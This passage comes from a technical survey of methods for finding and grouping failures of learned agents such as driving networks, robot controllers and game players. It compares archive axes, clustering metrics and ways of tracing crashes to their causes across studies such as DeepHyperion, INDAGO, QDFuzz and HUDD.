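The researchers later changed how the tool chooses parents. Instead of always picking filled cells at random, the newer version often favours parents with a high contribution score:

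contribution score = altered copies that entered the archive / times chosen as a parent

A digit scores 0.25 if the program has chosen it four times and its copies have entered the archive once. The change made little difference to the archive of gaps and boldness, but the archive of tilt and gaps gained more than 120 failure cells and nearly doubled its coverage. So the search method was partly responsible for the weak result for tilt and gaps. As with the robot arm, the axes and the search method have to be judged together.

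On a newly trained driving network, the ranking of the axes changed as well. The researchers counted cells with failures where the network's training roads had caused none. Lane position and turns, a mixed pair, had about 21 such cells. Lane position and steering variation, the outcome pair that had done best in the original experiment, had between 15 and 16, and steering variation with road curvature had 12. In the maps, the same amount of steering variation could go with success or failure, depending on lane position. This supports the suspicion that lane position, which is closely linked to the score, accounted for much of the result in the original experiment. The later driving tests did not include a pair made up only of settings.

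### Mario levels indexed by tiles or by play

The sharpest contrast between the two kinds of axis comes from a video game. In *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020) generated short *Super Mario Bros* levels with a neural network that turns 32 numbers into a layout. An automatic player that had won a competition in 2009 then played each level, and the score was the share of the level it completed. The search therefore looked for levels the player could finish rather than for failures, but the experiment still shows how well a search can fill different archives.

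One archive used two settings, the number of enemies and the number of tiles above a certain height. Another used eight yes-or-no outcomes:

- whether the player jumped, jumped high or jumped far
- whether it stomped on an enemy or killed one with a shell
- whether an enemy fell out of the level
- whether the player collected a mushroom or a coin

Another archive indexed levels by how much their tile patterns differed from those of two human-made levels, so its axes were again settings. Each method ran 20 times on each archive, with 10,000 levels per run. The table gives the average coverage in percent.

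| Method | Enemies and high tiles | Eight playing outcomes | Difference from two human-made levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 11.1 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| CMA-ES | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| MAP-Elites | 19.4 | 8.8 | 15.5 |
| CMA-ME | 21.5 | 9.4 | 17.4 |

MAP-Elites and CMA-ME clearly beat random sampling on the two setting archives, but no method did noticeably better than random on the outcome archive. That archive's grid of playing outcomes has only 256 cells, so the best and worst methods in the table are about three cells apart.

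Fontaine and colleagues attribute the empty cells to the player. It runs to the right-hand edge as fast as possible, regardless of points, so it misses most of the things the archive records. In one level it ran past several coins near the start. Even the levels people had made for the game's training set filled only 20 of the 256 cells, and the player didn't collect a mushroom or a coin in any of them.

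Many cells are also impossible to fill. A player can't jump high or far without jumping, which rules out three of the eight combinations of jump outcomes and leaves at most 160 cells. If the player never collected a mushroom or a coin, only 40 would remain. Random sampling filled about 23 cells, which would be more than half of the 40. The outcome archive may therefore have left the searches little room for improvement, which is a different problem from guiding them poorly.

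Yes-or-no outcomes probably also made the search harder to guide. If a change to a level makes the player jump slightly higher, but still below the threshold for a high jump, the new level stays in the same cell and the archive doesn't record the progress. Measuring the height of the jump in tiles would have captured it. The researchers had also tuned every method on the archive of enemies and high tiles before using the same parameters on the others. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an outcome archive can fail to help a search, but weak evidence that outcomes are usually worse.

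The setting archive also had a weakness. One of its levels contained many high tiles, so its cell suggests a lot of climbing, but the player finished without reaching most of those tiles. In a driving archive, a scenario with ten other vehicles could be just as misleading if nine of them stay out of the car's way.

Fontaine and colleagues also showed 91 people videos of the player in ten levels and asked how hard each level would be. Both settings predicted the ratings, but the number of high tiles had a much stronger effect than the number of enemies. The player mostly ignored enemies, whereas the number of high tiles changed what it did. Most participants said they had judged by how often and how far the player jumped.

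### Parameters against behaviour in robot design

An evolutionary search often stops improving because all its candidates become similar. The traditional remedy is to favour candidates with unusual parameters, such as the connection strengths in a robot's neural network, while a newer one is to favour candidates that behave unusually. Researchers who evolve robot controllers compared these two ways of keeping candidates diverse long before anyone built failure archives.

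*Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* (Mouret and Doncieux, 2012) compared the main ways of rewarding unusual behaviour on three robot tasks, with two ways of encoding the controller. Rewarding unusual behaviour substantially improved the search on every task with both encodings. The most efficient methods treated diversity as a separate goal alongside the task, instead of combining the two in a single score. A general measure based on the number of entries that differ between two behaviour records did at least as well as measures designed for a particular task.

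Very different networks can make a robot do the same thing, so a search that rewards unusual parameters can spend its time finding networks that all drive the robot into the same wall. Comparing behaviour avoids this, but someone has to decide which behaviour to compare. *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances*, a follow-up study, proposes using several measures, either by averaging them or by switching between them at random during the search. Switching takes less computation because the program doesn't have to compute every measure each time. A tester who can't decide between collision type and workload as archive axes could do something similar.

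*An Analysis of Phenotypic Diversity in Multi-Solution Optimization* (Hagg, Preuss and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on a much simpler task, designing eight-sided shapes. Sixteen numbers define a shape by moving its corners in and out or round the centre, and the score is its symmetry. The researchers ran two versions of one algorithm, Voronoi-Elites. One kept designs that differed in those 16 numbers, and the other kept designs that differed in area and circumference.

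Voronoi-Elites has no fixed grid. It stores every new design until the archive is full, then repeatedly finds the two most similar designs and deletes the one with the lower score. Two archives can therefore hold the same number of designs even if one compares designs by 16 numbers and the other by two. Hagg and colleagues measured variety by comparing the shapes pixel by pixel, which neither archive used to compare designs. This avoids both problems that make the robot-arm and Mario results hard to interpret.

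With 25 designs, the two archives were about equally varied. In larger archives of up to 400 designs, indexing by area and circumference gave more varied shapes, while indexing by the 16 parameters gave higher scores, although the gap in scores narrowed as the archives grew. Indexing by parameters gave less variety because several sets of parameter values can produce the same shape. For example, moving every corner one place round the centre changes all the angles, but the shape looks identical. An archive indexed by parameters can store both versions as different designs.

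Hagg and colleagues also trained a network to compress pictures of the shapes into a few numbers, and used these as axes. With two numbers, the shapes scored higher than with area and circumference and were about as varied. With five or ten, the shapes were around 50 percent more varied than with any other method, but their scores fell because mediocre designs no longer had to compete with good ones that looked similar.

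This experiment compares raw parameters with features calculated from them, although its vocabulary can suggest a comparison of settings with behaviour. Biologists would call the 16 numbers the genotype and the finished shape the phenotype, a word that also covers behaviour. But testers can calculate a shape's area without running an agent, so area would be a setting axis. For driving tests, this implies that road curvature should make a better axis than the coordinates of the road's points. Moving a whole road 100 metres east changes every east–west coordinate, but the car has the same bends to drive.

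### Why scenarios differ from controllers

People who evolve robot controllers want a robot that walks or finds its way out of a maze. Two networks that produce the same walk are copies of one solution, so discarding one loses almost nothing. In testing, the agent stays fixed and the search changes its surroundings. Discarding one of two scenarios that end in the same kind of crash could leave a fault in the agent, because the scenarios may reveal different faults. Robot design is therefore not enough reason to always index failure archives by behaviour.

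The parameters are also more informative in testing. A designer can learn very little from the connection strengths of a neural network, so there is hardly any reason to map them. But a tester can understand and reproduce conditions such as fog, curvature and the position of a pedestrian, and perhaps rule them out in the instructions for use.

Experiments in robot design also measure success differently. The 2012 comparison used behavioural diversity to improve an evolutionary search for a controller that does the task. Such a search can succeed without keeping anything apart, so the comparison is evidence about how to guide a search but does not show whether a finished archive separates failures with different causes.

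The reasoning applies better to guiding the search. A search that varies only the roads can waste many tests on uneventful drives, much as a search for controllers wastes tests on networks that behave alike. The argument is weaker for an agent with a narrow range of behaviour, such as the Mario player, because the search can fill few cells in an archive of its behaviour and so has few parents to draw on.

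### No direct comparison with known faults

No published study seems to have run a setting archive and an outcome archive on one agent whose faults were known beforehand. DeepHyperion comes closest, but it counted failures and cells without tracing them to separate faults. Its driving network learned from an autopilot's trips on 30 random roads, so its failure counts are not a guide to current driving software. No one seems to have replicated these comparisons in 2025 or 2026. Q-DIG and Q-DEG, two searches from 2026, each used only one kind of axis.

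A proper comparison would test separation and guidance separately. To test separation, a researcher could plant several faults in an agent, collect one large set of failures by random sampling, and sort it into both archives. Any difference in the number of planted faults still represented in each archive would come from the axes. To test guidance, the researcher could run the same search once with each archive, store equal numbers of scenarios as Hagg and colleagues did, and count the planted faults each search triggered at any point. An outcome archive could do better on the guidance test and worse on the separation test, for example if it led the search to a new fault and then overwrote the only scenario that revealed it.

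## Input and output diversity measured after the search

Testers can also measure diversity after a search by sorting the failures it found into groups. This works even if the search kept no archive, so they can compare methods that used different axes or none. Most studies report both input diversity, the variation among failing scenarios that setting axes record, and output diversity, the variation among the agent's failing runs that outcome axes record.

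### From failures to clusters

The usual procedure comes from *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), which tested agents that park a car, keep a humanoid robot on its feet and drive along a track. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) added the compression in step 2.

1. Pool the failures from all the searches under comparison. Each scenario is a list of numbers, such as the 24 that describe a car park. Each run is a record of the car's position, or the robot's height, at every time step. Shorter runs get zeros at the end until all records have the same length.
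2. Compress the scenarios and the runs separately by principal component analysis, which replaces many numbers with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible.
3. Divide each set into k clusters of similar items.
4. Choose k by comparing how well different numbers of clusters fit.
5. Count the clusters that each search reached, and measure how evenly its failures are spread over them.

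Step 4 uses the silhouette score. If a is an item's average distance from the others in its cluster, and b is its average distance from the items in the nearest other cluster, then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An average close to 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart. The program starts with two clusters and accepts a larger number only if the average score is at least 20 percent higher than the best so far. If two clusters score 0.50, for example, five clusters must score at least 0.60. Since no score can exceed 1, a score above 0.83 for two clusters rules out using more clusters. Biagiola and Tonella chose this rule to prevent random fluctuations in the score from creating extra clusters.

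Step 5 uses entropy, divided by its largest possible value:

evenness = H / log₂ k

H is the entropy of the failures found by the search over the k clusters. If a search finds eight failures, two in each of four clusters, the evenness is 1. If one cluster has five and the others have one each, the evenness drops to 0.77, even though the search still reached every cluster.

The added zeros can distort the clusters of runs. If one robot falls after 70 steps and another after 200, the first record has zeros in 130 places where the second has heights of a metre or more. The program may therefore separate early falls from late ones even when they have the same cause.

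### More failures without more variety

Biagiola and Tonella's tool, INDAGO, trains a neural network on the scenarios that the agent passed and failed while it was learning. The network predicts which new scenarios will cause failures, so the tool needs to simulate only those most likely to do so. The table compares two of the search methods they tried with these predictions, both starting from failures recorded during training: hill climbing, which improves one scenario at a time, and a genetic algorithm, which alters and recombines a whole population. Each search produced 100 scenarios, and the figures are averages over ten searches.

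| Task | Search | Failures | Input evenness | Output evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Hill climbing | 13 | 93% | 59% |
| Parking | Genetic algorithm | 27 | 2% | 29% |
| Driving | Hill climbing | 11 | 84% | 87% |
| Driving | Genetic algorithm | 42 | 98% | 13% |

On the parking task, the genetic algorithm found twice as many failures as hill climbing, but nearly all its failing scenarios were of one kind. On the driving task, it found almost four times as many as hill climbing. Judged by the roads alone, these failures were the most varied in the table, but the car's failing runs were nearly all alike. (With two clusters, an evenness of 13 percent corresponds to a split of about 98 to 2.)

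Bartlett and colleagues changed the search to also reward scenarios that differed from those already selected. Over 50 repetitions of the parking task, the genetic version of INDAGO found a median of 14.5 failures in five output clusters, while the new method found ten failures in seven clusters. On the driving task, the new method raised the median number of output clusters from 3 to 5.5 and output evenness from 34 to 72 percent. Input evenness did not change significantly, although the search had aimed for varied roads.

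They also tried several versions of their own method. On the driving task, one version found 50 failures and another found 30, but their median numbers of output clusters were six and five. The number of clusters varied so much between repetitions that the difference between six and five means little.

Automatically grouping failures by behaviour can also shorten a long list considerably. *Dynasto* reduced roughly 200 unique failures to about 12 patterns for each driving system tested.

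### Six methods on three tasks

Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five methods that generate and run large numbers of scenarios. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every search five times. The tasks were the toy car in a valley, the two-legged robot Bipedal Walker and city driving in CARLA. Besides random testing and MDPFuzz, the methods were:

- CureFuzz, which favours scenarios that a neural network finds unfamiliar
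- G-Model, which proposes scenarios with a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images
- SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it looks too much like previous ones
- QDFuzz, the behaviour-archive search by Mazouni and colleagues

The table gives average results for the two harder tasks.

| Method | Walker: failures | Input clusters | Output clusters | CARLA: failures | Input clusters | Output clusters |
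|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 77 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On Bipedal Walker, QDFuzz had the most output clusters but only 2.0 input clusters, while SeqDivFuzz had the most input clusters but only 2.0 output clusters. On CARLA, CureFuzz had the most input clusters and G-Model the most output clusters. MDPFuzz found the most failures on both tasks, but its failing runs in CARLA formed only two clusters.

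Only one difference in each of these contrasts is well supported. SeqDivFuzz's average of 8.0 input clusters has a standard deviation of 6.0 over five searches, so its true average could be much closer to 2, but the gap in output clusters between QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz is far too large to be due to chance. On CARLA, CureFuzz's lead over G-Model in input clusters is just as clear, but the difference in output clusters, 7.4 against 10.4, is about the size of its standard error.

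On Bipedal Walker, QDFuzz had 16.4 output clusters, but random testing had 15.8, so this result isn't good evidence for outcome axes either. Mazouni and colleagues had also found no significant advantage in variety on this task. The number of failures may explain part of the pattern. The three methods with thousands of failures had between 13 and 16 output clusters, while the three with 1,050 or fewer all had two. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of failures from each method before clustering. The number of failures can't explain everything, though, because on CARLA SeqDivFuzz had the fewest failures and the second-highest number of output clusters.

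Kang and colleagues report SeqDivFuzz's results on Bipedal Walker inconsistently. They describe its 8 clusters in one sentence as the highest output diversity, but their table lists them under inputs. The table is almost certainly right, because they say elsewhere that QDFuzz had the highest output diversity in the same results, and they later tell testers that SeqDivFuzz has high input diversity and low output diversity. The inconsistency matters because the summary of the study says SeqDivFuzz finds diverse crash behaviours, which its results on Bipedal Walker contradict. In significance tests that combined the three tasks, SeqDivFuzz was in the lower of two groups for output diversity, and no method differed significantly from the others for input diversity.

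### What a count of 2.0 means

The study contains 36 average cluster counts, two for each method on each task. Twenty of them are exactly 2.0, with no variation across the five searches, and none is lower. The procedure starts with two clusters because the silhouette score needs a second cluster for comparison, so 2 is probably the lowest count a method could get.

That holds if the researchers clustered each method's failures separately, and the results suggest they did. With a shared set of clusters, some method would probably have reached only one of them at some point. Bipedal Walker would also have had at least eight input clusters, and random testing's 8,000 failures would have fallen into only two of them, which seems implausible.

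A cluster count of 2 can mean two distinct groups of failures, a single group, or failures so evenly scattered that no larger number of clusters fits much better than two. Random testing draws from the whole range of scenarios, yet it had 2.0 input clusters on all three tasks. CureFuzz also had 2.0 on Bipedal Walker, where it began with 1,000 scenarios and found exactly 1,000 failures in every search, probably one from each. Its failing scenarios should therefore have been about as widely scattered as the starting ones.

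The input count therefore seems to rise when failures form clumps, which isn't the same as covering a wide range of conditions. SeqDivFuzz may have had more input clusters because its 97 failures came in small families of similar scenarios, in which case a higher count could mean a narrower search.

Results can also depend on the chosen number of clusters, k. *DreamTest* clusters the failing runs with every k from 2 to 40 instead of choosing one. Its method covered the most clusters for almost every k, which is stronger evidence than a lead at one value.

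### Blocks and isolated points

Another way to measure input diversity is to calculate how far each scenario is from its neighbours. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) used the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour to estimate how much of the scenario space each method's 10,000 tests filled. On the toy-car task, the tests from Mazouni and colleagues' method filled about 30 percent as much space as random tests.

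Kang and colleagues counted slightly more input clusters for the same method than for random testing on this task, 2.4 compared with 2.0. Lin and colleagues used a different agent and included tests that it passed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they show that a search can look more varied than random testing by one measure of input diversity and much less varied by another.

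According to Lin and colleagues, the spread is narrow because the search concentrates on altering failures it has already found. It found many failures this way, but in another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, it missed those that occurred when the cart started at rest near the left edge. A search that looks for new behaviour can therefore leave whole regions of settings untested.

They also studied where failures lie among the possible settings. For three tasks (the cart and pole, the toy car and Lunar Lander), they trained three agents per task, using different learning algorithms. They ran up to 100,000 tests per task, spread evenly over the settings, with extra tests where the task is hardest. They left out the humanoid robot, whose scenarios have 47 parameters. Testing just two values of each in every combination would take about 140 trillion runs.

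Many failures formed solid blocks in or near the regions where the task is hardest, such as the limits of the cart's starting position and speed. Agents trained with different algorithms had such blocks in each task. Other failures were isolated points, surrounded by scenarios that the agent handled well.

Indexing by scenario settings works well for blocks of failures, provided the tester picks the settings that define them. Each block then fills a few neighbouring cells, and the map may remain useful after developers retrain the agent with another algorithm. Isolated failures are easy to lose. An archive drops one if its cell contains a worse failure, and a clustering program usually assigns it to the nearest large group, so it doesn't add to the number of groups. Yet an isolated failure may be the only sign of a separate fault. A block may also contain failures from several faults that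 all appear when the task gets hard.

### Failure clusters made of settings

A "failure cluster" is not always a group of similar failures. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) tested CARLA's built-in driver with two other cars whose movements a language model planned. When the search stalled, a stronger model advised the first on what to try next. A scenario lasts up to 60 seconds, divided into six ten-second segments. For each segment, the plan gives each of the two cars a target speed and one of eight positions around the tested car.

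The researchers turned each plan into a fingerprint of 12 entries, one for each car in each segment. Each entry contains only settings: the car, the segment, the target position and the target speed, which is grouped into bands of ten miles per hour. The fingerprint doesn't include whether there was a crash, where the cars collided or what the tested car did.

Ghazal and colleagues then counted every distinct fingerprint among the colliding scenarios as a failure cluster. There are about 10²¹ possible fingerprints, so exact matches are unlikely unless a search repeats itself. Raising one car's target speed from 29 to 31 miles per hour in one segment creates a new cluster. Collisions ended the run after about 17 seconds on average, so in a typical failure the last four segments never took place. Two plans that differ only in those segments would produce the same crash but still count as two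 clusters.

The method averaged 404.7 failure clusters per search, from about 409 collisions. In the table, ChatScene has a language model write scenario scripts, and PAFOT is a genetic search over the same eight positions. The figures are from the first of two experiments, in which the tested car drove at the speed limit.

| Method | Scenarios that ended in a collision | Failure clusters per 100 scenarios |
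|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 91.1% | 90.1 |
| ChatScene | 52.4% | 51.9 |
| PAFOT | 77.7% | 50.1 |

The two columns are nearly identical for Teach-to-Crash and ChatScene because almost every collision had its own fingerprint, so the number of clusters mostly reflects the number of collisions. Ghazal and colleagues conclude that ChatScene's varied proposals lead to fewer collision outcomes, but they did not measure outcomes, and ChatScene's scenarios simply caused fewer crashes. The comparison with PAFOT is more informative because PAFOT repeated many of its colliding plans.

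### Do runs in one cluster share a cause?

Kang and colleagues checked whether their output clusters correspond to causes, using heat maps of how much each part of the robot's input influenced its decisions at each step. In two runs from one cluster, Bipedal Walker was moving slowly, lost its support and fell forwards. In two runs from another cluster, it failed to regain its balance and fell backwards. The researchers conclude that different clusters have different root causes, and that the number of clusters reflects the variety of crashes "to some degree".

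Four runs from two clusters are very little evidence when a single search finds thousands of failures in up to 16 clusters. The check is also partly circular, because the program had grouped the runs by how the robot moved, so forward and backward falls were likely to end up in different clusters. Both kinds of fall could still have the same cause, such as one fault in the robot's balance. The heat maps show what influenced the robot's decisions, but not whether fixing one kind of fall would also fix the other.

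Another of their experiments shows that failures can look similar even when they begin differently. The methods' failures came from almost entirely different starting scenarios, but a program trained on one method's failures to recognise the last 25 steps before a fall was 93 to 100 percent accurate on every other method's. This is useful for a warning system, but a robot about to fall may look much the same whatever made it lose its balance.

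The researchers also trained the robot further on each method's failures and then searched for new ones. After training on SeqDivFuzz's failures, all six methods found between 2 and 80 percent fewer failures than before. After training on QDFuzz's failures, QDFuzz itself found 42 percent fewer, but random testing found 15 percent more and MDPFuzz 31 percent more. SeqDivFuzz's failures thus led to the broader improvement, even though their behaviour was less varied. This is a reason not to treat output diversity as a measure of usefulness, although the result comes from one robot and retraining changes the whole network at once. On a separate set of 1,000 random scenarios, the failure rate after training on SeqDivFuzz's failures was still 1.6 percent, but a set that small could easily miss a modest improvement.

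Like archive cells, clusters can split one cause across several groups or merge several causes into one. Homogeneity and completeness would measure these errors, but only for failures whose faults are already known. Kang and colleagues describe a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different starting positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted too slowly. The scenarios are almost the same and the crashes may look alike, so input and output clustering could each put both crashes in one group and count two faults as one.

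## Tracing archived failures to their causes

A failure archive stores the parameters of every scenario in it, so a tester can rerun any failure with one thing changed and see whether the agent still fails. Two failures in different cells or clusters may have different causes, and the tester can use these reruns to check whether they do.

### One cost term and two triggers

Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed scenarios from different parts of their joystick archives, mainly to make sure that the time-outs came from the robot's program and not from the simulator. The replayed scenarios included the two in which the robot got stuck at the wrong bottle. One had very noisy input, and the other had near-perfect steering but one bottle closely behind the other.

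The robot's program assumes that the user is trying to reach an object at low cost. The cost is constant far from an object, but within a set distance it is lower and falls linearly as the hand approaches. This drop made the robot overconfident about any object its hand came near. Noisy steering can bring the hand that close to the wrong bottle, and so can a straight path to a bottle behind it.

Once the robot was certain, the simulated user could not correct it. The arm's velocity is a sum:

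arm velocity = robot's command + user's command

Near a waypoint, the simulated user pushed so gently that the robot's command could cancel the user's.

Removing the falling part of the cost fixed both failures, so the human-variation axis had put two failures with the same cause in distant cells. An axis for the robot's belief in a wrong goal would probably have put the failures close together, since the robot was overconfident about the wrong bottle in both. The researchers tried the repair on only these two examples, so other time-outs in the archive may have other causes. They don't recommend removing the falling part permanently, because it helps users line the hand up with an object, and instead suggest making the distance at which the cost starts to fall proportional to the distance between the objects.

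Neither axis of the archive measured whether the bottles were aligned. Two bottles eight centimetres apart can stand side by side or one behind the other, and both arrangements compete for the same cells. The map could show that near-perfect users sometimes fail, but someone had to replay a failure to see why. Alignment would be easy to add as a setting axis, for example as the angle between the robot's line of approach and the line joining the bottles. Fontaine and Nikolaidis propose a follow-up search with an axis of this kind. More generally, they advise choosing initial axes, examining the failures, creating new axes from what the failures reveal and testing again.

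There are also good reasons to keep the two triggers apart. A user who can't change the robot's program can avoid placing one bottle behind another but can do little about an unsteady hand. If the archive had kept only the failure with noisy input, programmers might have smoothed the joystick signal without fixing the failure with aligned bottles. With both failures in the archive, any repair has to work for both. Keeping them apart takes more work, however, because the archive had nearly 1,600 filled cells and nothing in it showed which of the time-outs shared a fault.

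### Twelve patterns from 200 crashes

Replaying two scenarios is easy, but a search can produce hundreds. *Dynasto* tested two driving programs on a simulated two-lane motorway, where another trained program drove a second car to provoke crashes. The researchers reduced about 200 crashes for each driving program to about 12 patterns before looking for causes.

The researchers first discarded crashes that the other car had made very hard to avoid. If it cut in or braked in front of the tested car, it had to leave a safe gap:

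safe gap = difference in braking distances + distance driven in 0.2 seconds + 5 metres

The gap is 10 metres when both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, and 32.5 metres when the car in front is doing only 20. The remaining crashes are more likely to come from a weakness in the tested program, though the rule doesn't identify the weakness.

They then grouped the runs in four steps:

1. A program labels every time step with an event, such as "the other car cuts in ahead", "the other car slows down in the same lane" or "nothing".
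2. It compares two runs by counting how many labels it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one list into the other.
3. It links each run to its most similar runs and gives closer pairs stronger links.
4. An algorithm called Leiden divides this network into groups with many links inside them and few between them.

The count in step 2 treats a change in timing like a change in events. Suppose the other car cuts in at step four, brakes in the tested car's lane at steps seven and eight, and a crash follows at step nine. If the same events all happen two steps earlier, the program deletes two labels, so the distance is 2. If that car brakes in the other lane instead, the program replaces two labels, and the distance is also 2.

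The researchers tuned the method on about 100 scenarios sorted into seven known groups. The groups it produces therefore reflect which interactions people consider similar, which may not match the causes of the failures. The researchers preferred Leiden because it assigns every run to a group, while many other methods leave outliers for people to inspect. This saves time, but a rare fault may be among the runs that another method would have left as outliers.

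In videos from the groups, the researchers mostly saw the tested car change lanes without enough room or fail to brake when the car ahead slowed down. Some of the lane changes ended in a side collision, and in others the car behind hit the tested car. In another pattern, the tested car copied the other car's lane change and ran into its side.

The videos can show that the tested car did something unsafe, but not how many faults caused the 12 patterns. The side collisions and the rear-end crashes after a lane change could both occur because the network underestimates the room it needs. When the car fails to brake, the network may have misjudged the gap, or its training may have put too much weight on speed. A tester could rerun stored crashes with the network's input changed so that the other car appears five metres closer than it is. If the side collisions and the rear-end crashes both disappeared,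 a shared error in estimating distance would be a more likely cause. *Dynasto* did not try such interventions.

### Nine bugs behind 57,000 crashes

Ordinary software offers a better check on grouping methods, because developers eventually fix the bugs. If an input crashes the old version of a program but not the version with a particular fix, the input triggers the bug that the fix removed. *FuzzerAid* (2022), a tool for grouping crashes, uses this test to check its groups.

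In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) traced crashes to the fixes that stopped them in cxxfilt, a small program that makes the coded names in compiled C++ software readable. They used two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, which feed a program altered inputs until it crashes, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. They then built 812 later versions of cxxfilt and ran every input on each, with extra checks for memory errors that no longer caused a visible crash. They also inspected each change that stopped a crash and split one batch of changes into five separate fixes. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the crashes.

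They then tested two common ways of counting distinct crashes. AFL treats a crash as new if the run took a step through the code that no earlier crash had taken, or skipped one that all earlier crashes had taken. This method gave 57,044 distinct crashes, more than 6,300 for every real bug. Stack hashing groups crashes by the functions that were active at the moment of the crash. Using the three most recent functions, it gave 595 groups, about 66 for every real bug. The table shows six of the nine bugs.

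| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack-hash groups | Groups with no other bug in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 343 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 119 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 4 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 1 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Stack hashing split bug B into 362 groups, and about 16 percent of all groups contained crashes from more than one bug. Bug G was the only one of the nine bugs without a group to itself, so a tester who kept one crash per group could miss it. A failure archive can likewise lose a cause that has no cell of its own.

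The number of functions compared determines how finely crashes are grouped, as cell width does in an archive. Suppose a faulty function damages some text, and the program crashes two functions later when it tries to print that text. Comparing the last three functions identifies the bug correctly. Comparing five splits the bug into several groups if different parts of the program call the faulty function, and comparing two merges it with any other bug that damages the text earlier. Some tools therefore compute two hashes, a coarse one from function names and a finer one that adds line numbers (*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, 2018).

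Miscounting also affected the comparison of the fuzzers. By AFL's own count, AFLFast found many more distinct crashes than AFL, a highly significant difference, but it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not quite significant. Studies that rank search methods by distinct agent failures run the same risk, although the factors of 66 and 6,300 come from a single program and may be very different elsewhere.

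It also helps to compare failing runs with passing ones. *Improving Test Distance for Failure Clustering with Hypergraph Modelling* (An, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) describes a program with faults in parts 3 and 4. The first failing test runs parts 2, 3 and 5, the second runs parts 1 and 4, and the third runs parts 2, 4 and 5. The second and third tests both fail because of part 4, but they share no other part, so the first and third look more alike because they share parts 2 and 5. Those two parts also run in passing tests, which makes them poor clues. The paper's measure gives a shared part more weight the fewer tests run it, and also allows for how many parts each test runs. It rates the similarity of the second and third tests at 0.55, and that of the first and third at 0.42.

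On Java and C programs with up to seven known faults, this method found exactly the right groups in 418 of 605 cases. Some cases were easy because they had very few failing tests, and An and colleagues left out failures that occurred only when several faults combined. The idea would also suit driving runs. If two crashes share a swerve that never happens in safe runs, that is a better clue to a common cause than a shared stretch of ordinary cruising, however long.

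Bug fixes are harder to use to trace failures in learned agents, because a failure may disappear by chance after retraining and return in the next version. A tester could retrain the agent several times with different random seeds and check which archived failures consistently disappear together. Planting known faults would give a firmer answer, though planted faults may be easier to tell apart than real ones.

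### Grouping by the network's response

Two related methods combine internal-state information with scenario settings. HUDD, from *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), groups images on which a neural network made errors. Its main tests used networks that determine a driver's gaze direction, whether the eyes are closed, or the head position from camera images. These networks interpret images rather than choose actions, but a driving agent may rely on similar ones.

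HUDD traces each wrong answer back through the network and scores every neuron by how much it contributed. It then groups images with similar scores, using the layer that gives the tightest groups. HUDD forms its clusters from these heat maps of scores, whereas Kang and colleagues used heat maps of the same general kind to check a few finished clusters.

The gaze network's errors show why a wrong answer alone is a poor guide to its cause. The network had eight possible answers, such as "top centre" and "top left", but none for an eye looking straight ahead. HUDD grouped images of such eyes together, although the network had labelled some "top centre" and others "top left". Another group also contained images wrongly labelled "top centre", but these eyes were looking just far enough to the right to count as "top right". An archive indexed by the network's answer would have separated some of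 the straight-ahead images from each other and put some of them with the borderline cases. More training images can help with borderline cases, but the missing category requires a new output.

To check the groups, the researchers listed simulator parameter values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two answers. A group passed if one of these parameters varied at most half as much within the group as among all misjudged images, and its average within the group was close to one of the listed values.

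| Network | Misjudged images | Groups | Groups that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 13 of 15 |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 15 of 17 |

(The paper gives the number of gaze groups as 16 in one place and 15 in another.)

Several groups that failed this check are evidence for internal-state axes. Some closed-eye groups consisted of images of narrow, almond-shaped eyes, a feature no simulator parameter controlled. In two head-position groups, the faces showed white teeth, which did not appear in the training images. The network's response separated these groups, which no axis based on the listed parameters could have done.

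The causes are plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not fix them one at a time. They retrained each network on new images that resembled the groups, with equal numbers for each group. Accuracy on head positions rose from 44 to 68 percent, but retraining without HUDD's choice of images raised it to almost 67 percent. Across six networks, HUDD beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Most of the gain therefore came from additional training, so it is weak evidence that each group had its own cause.

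An engineer still has to look at the images in each group and guess what they have in common. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, automated this step with a method called SEDE, which also works for photographs of real people. For each HUDD group, SEDE runs three searches in a simulator:

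1. It looks for varied images that produce a network response typical of the group.
2. For each of these, it looks for a similar image in the group that the network misjudges.
3. For each misjudged image, it looks for the most similar image that the network judges correctly.

A program then learns rules that separate the misjudged images from the correctly judged ones, using only the simulator's settings. One rule might predict an error when the head is turned more than about 50 degrees, and another when it is turned less but also tilted more than 60 degrees.

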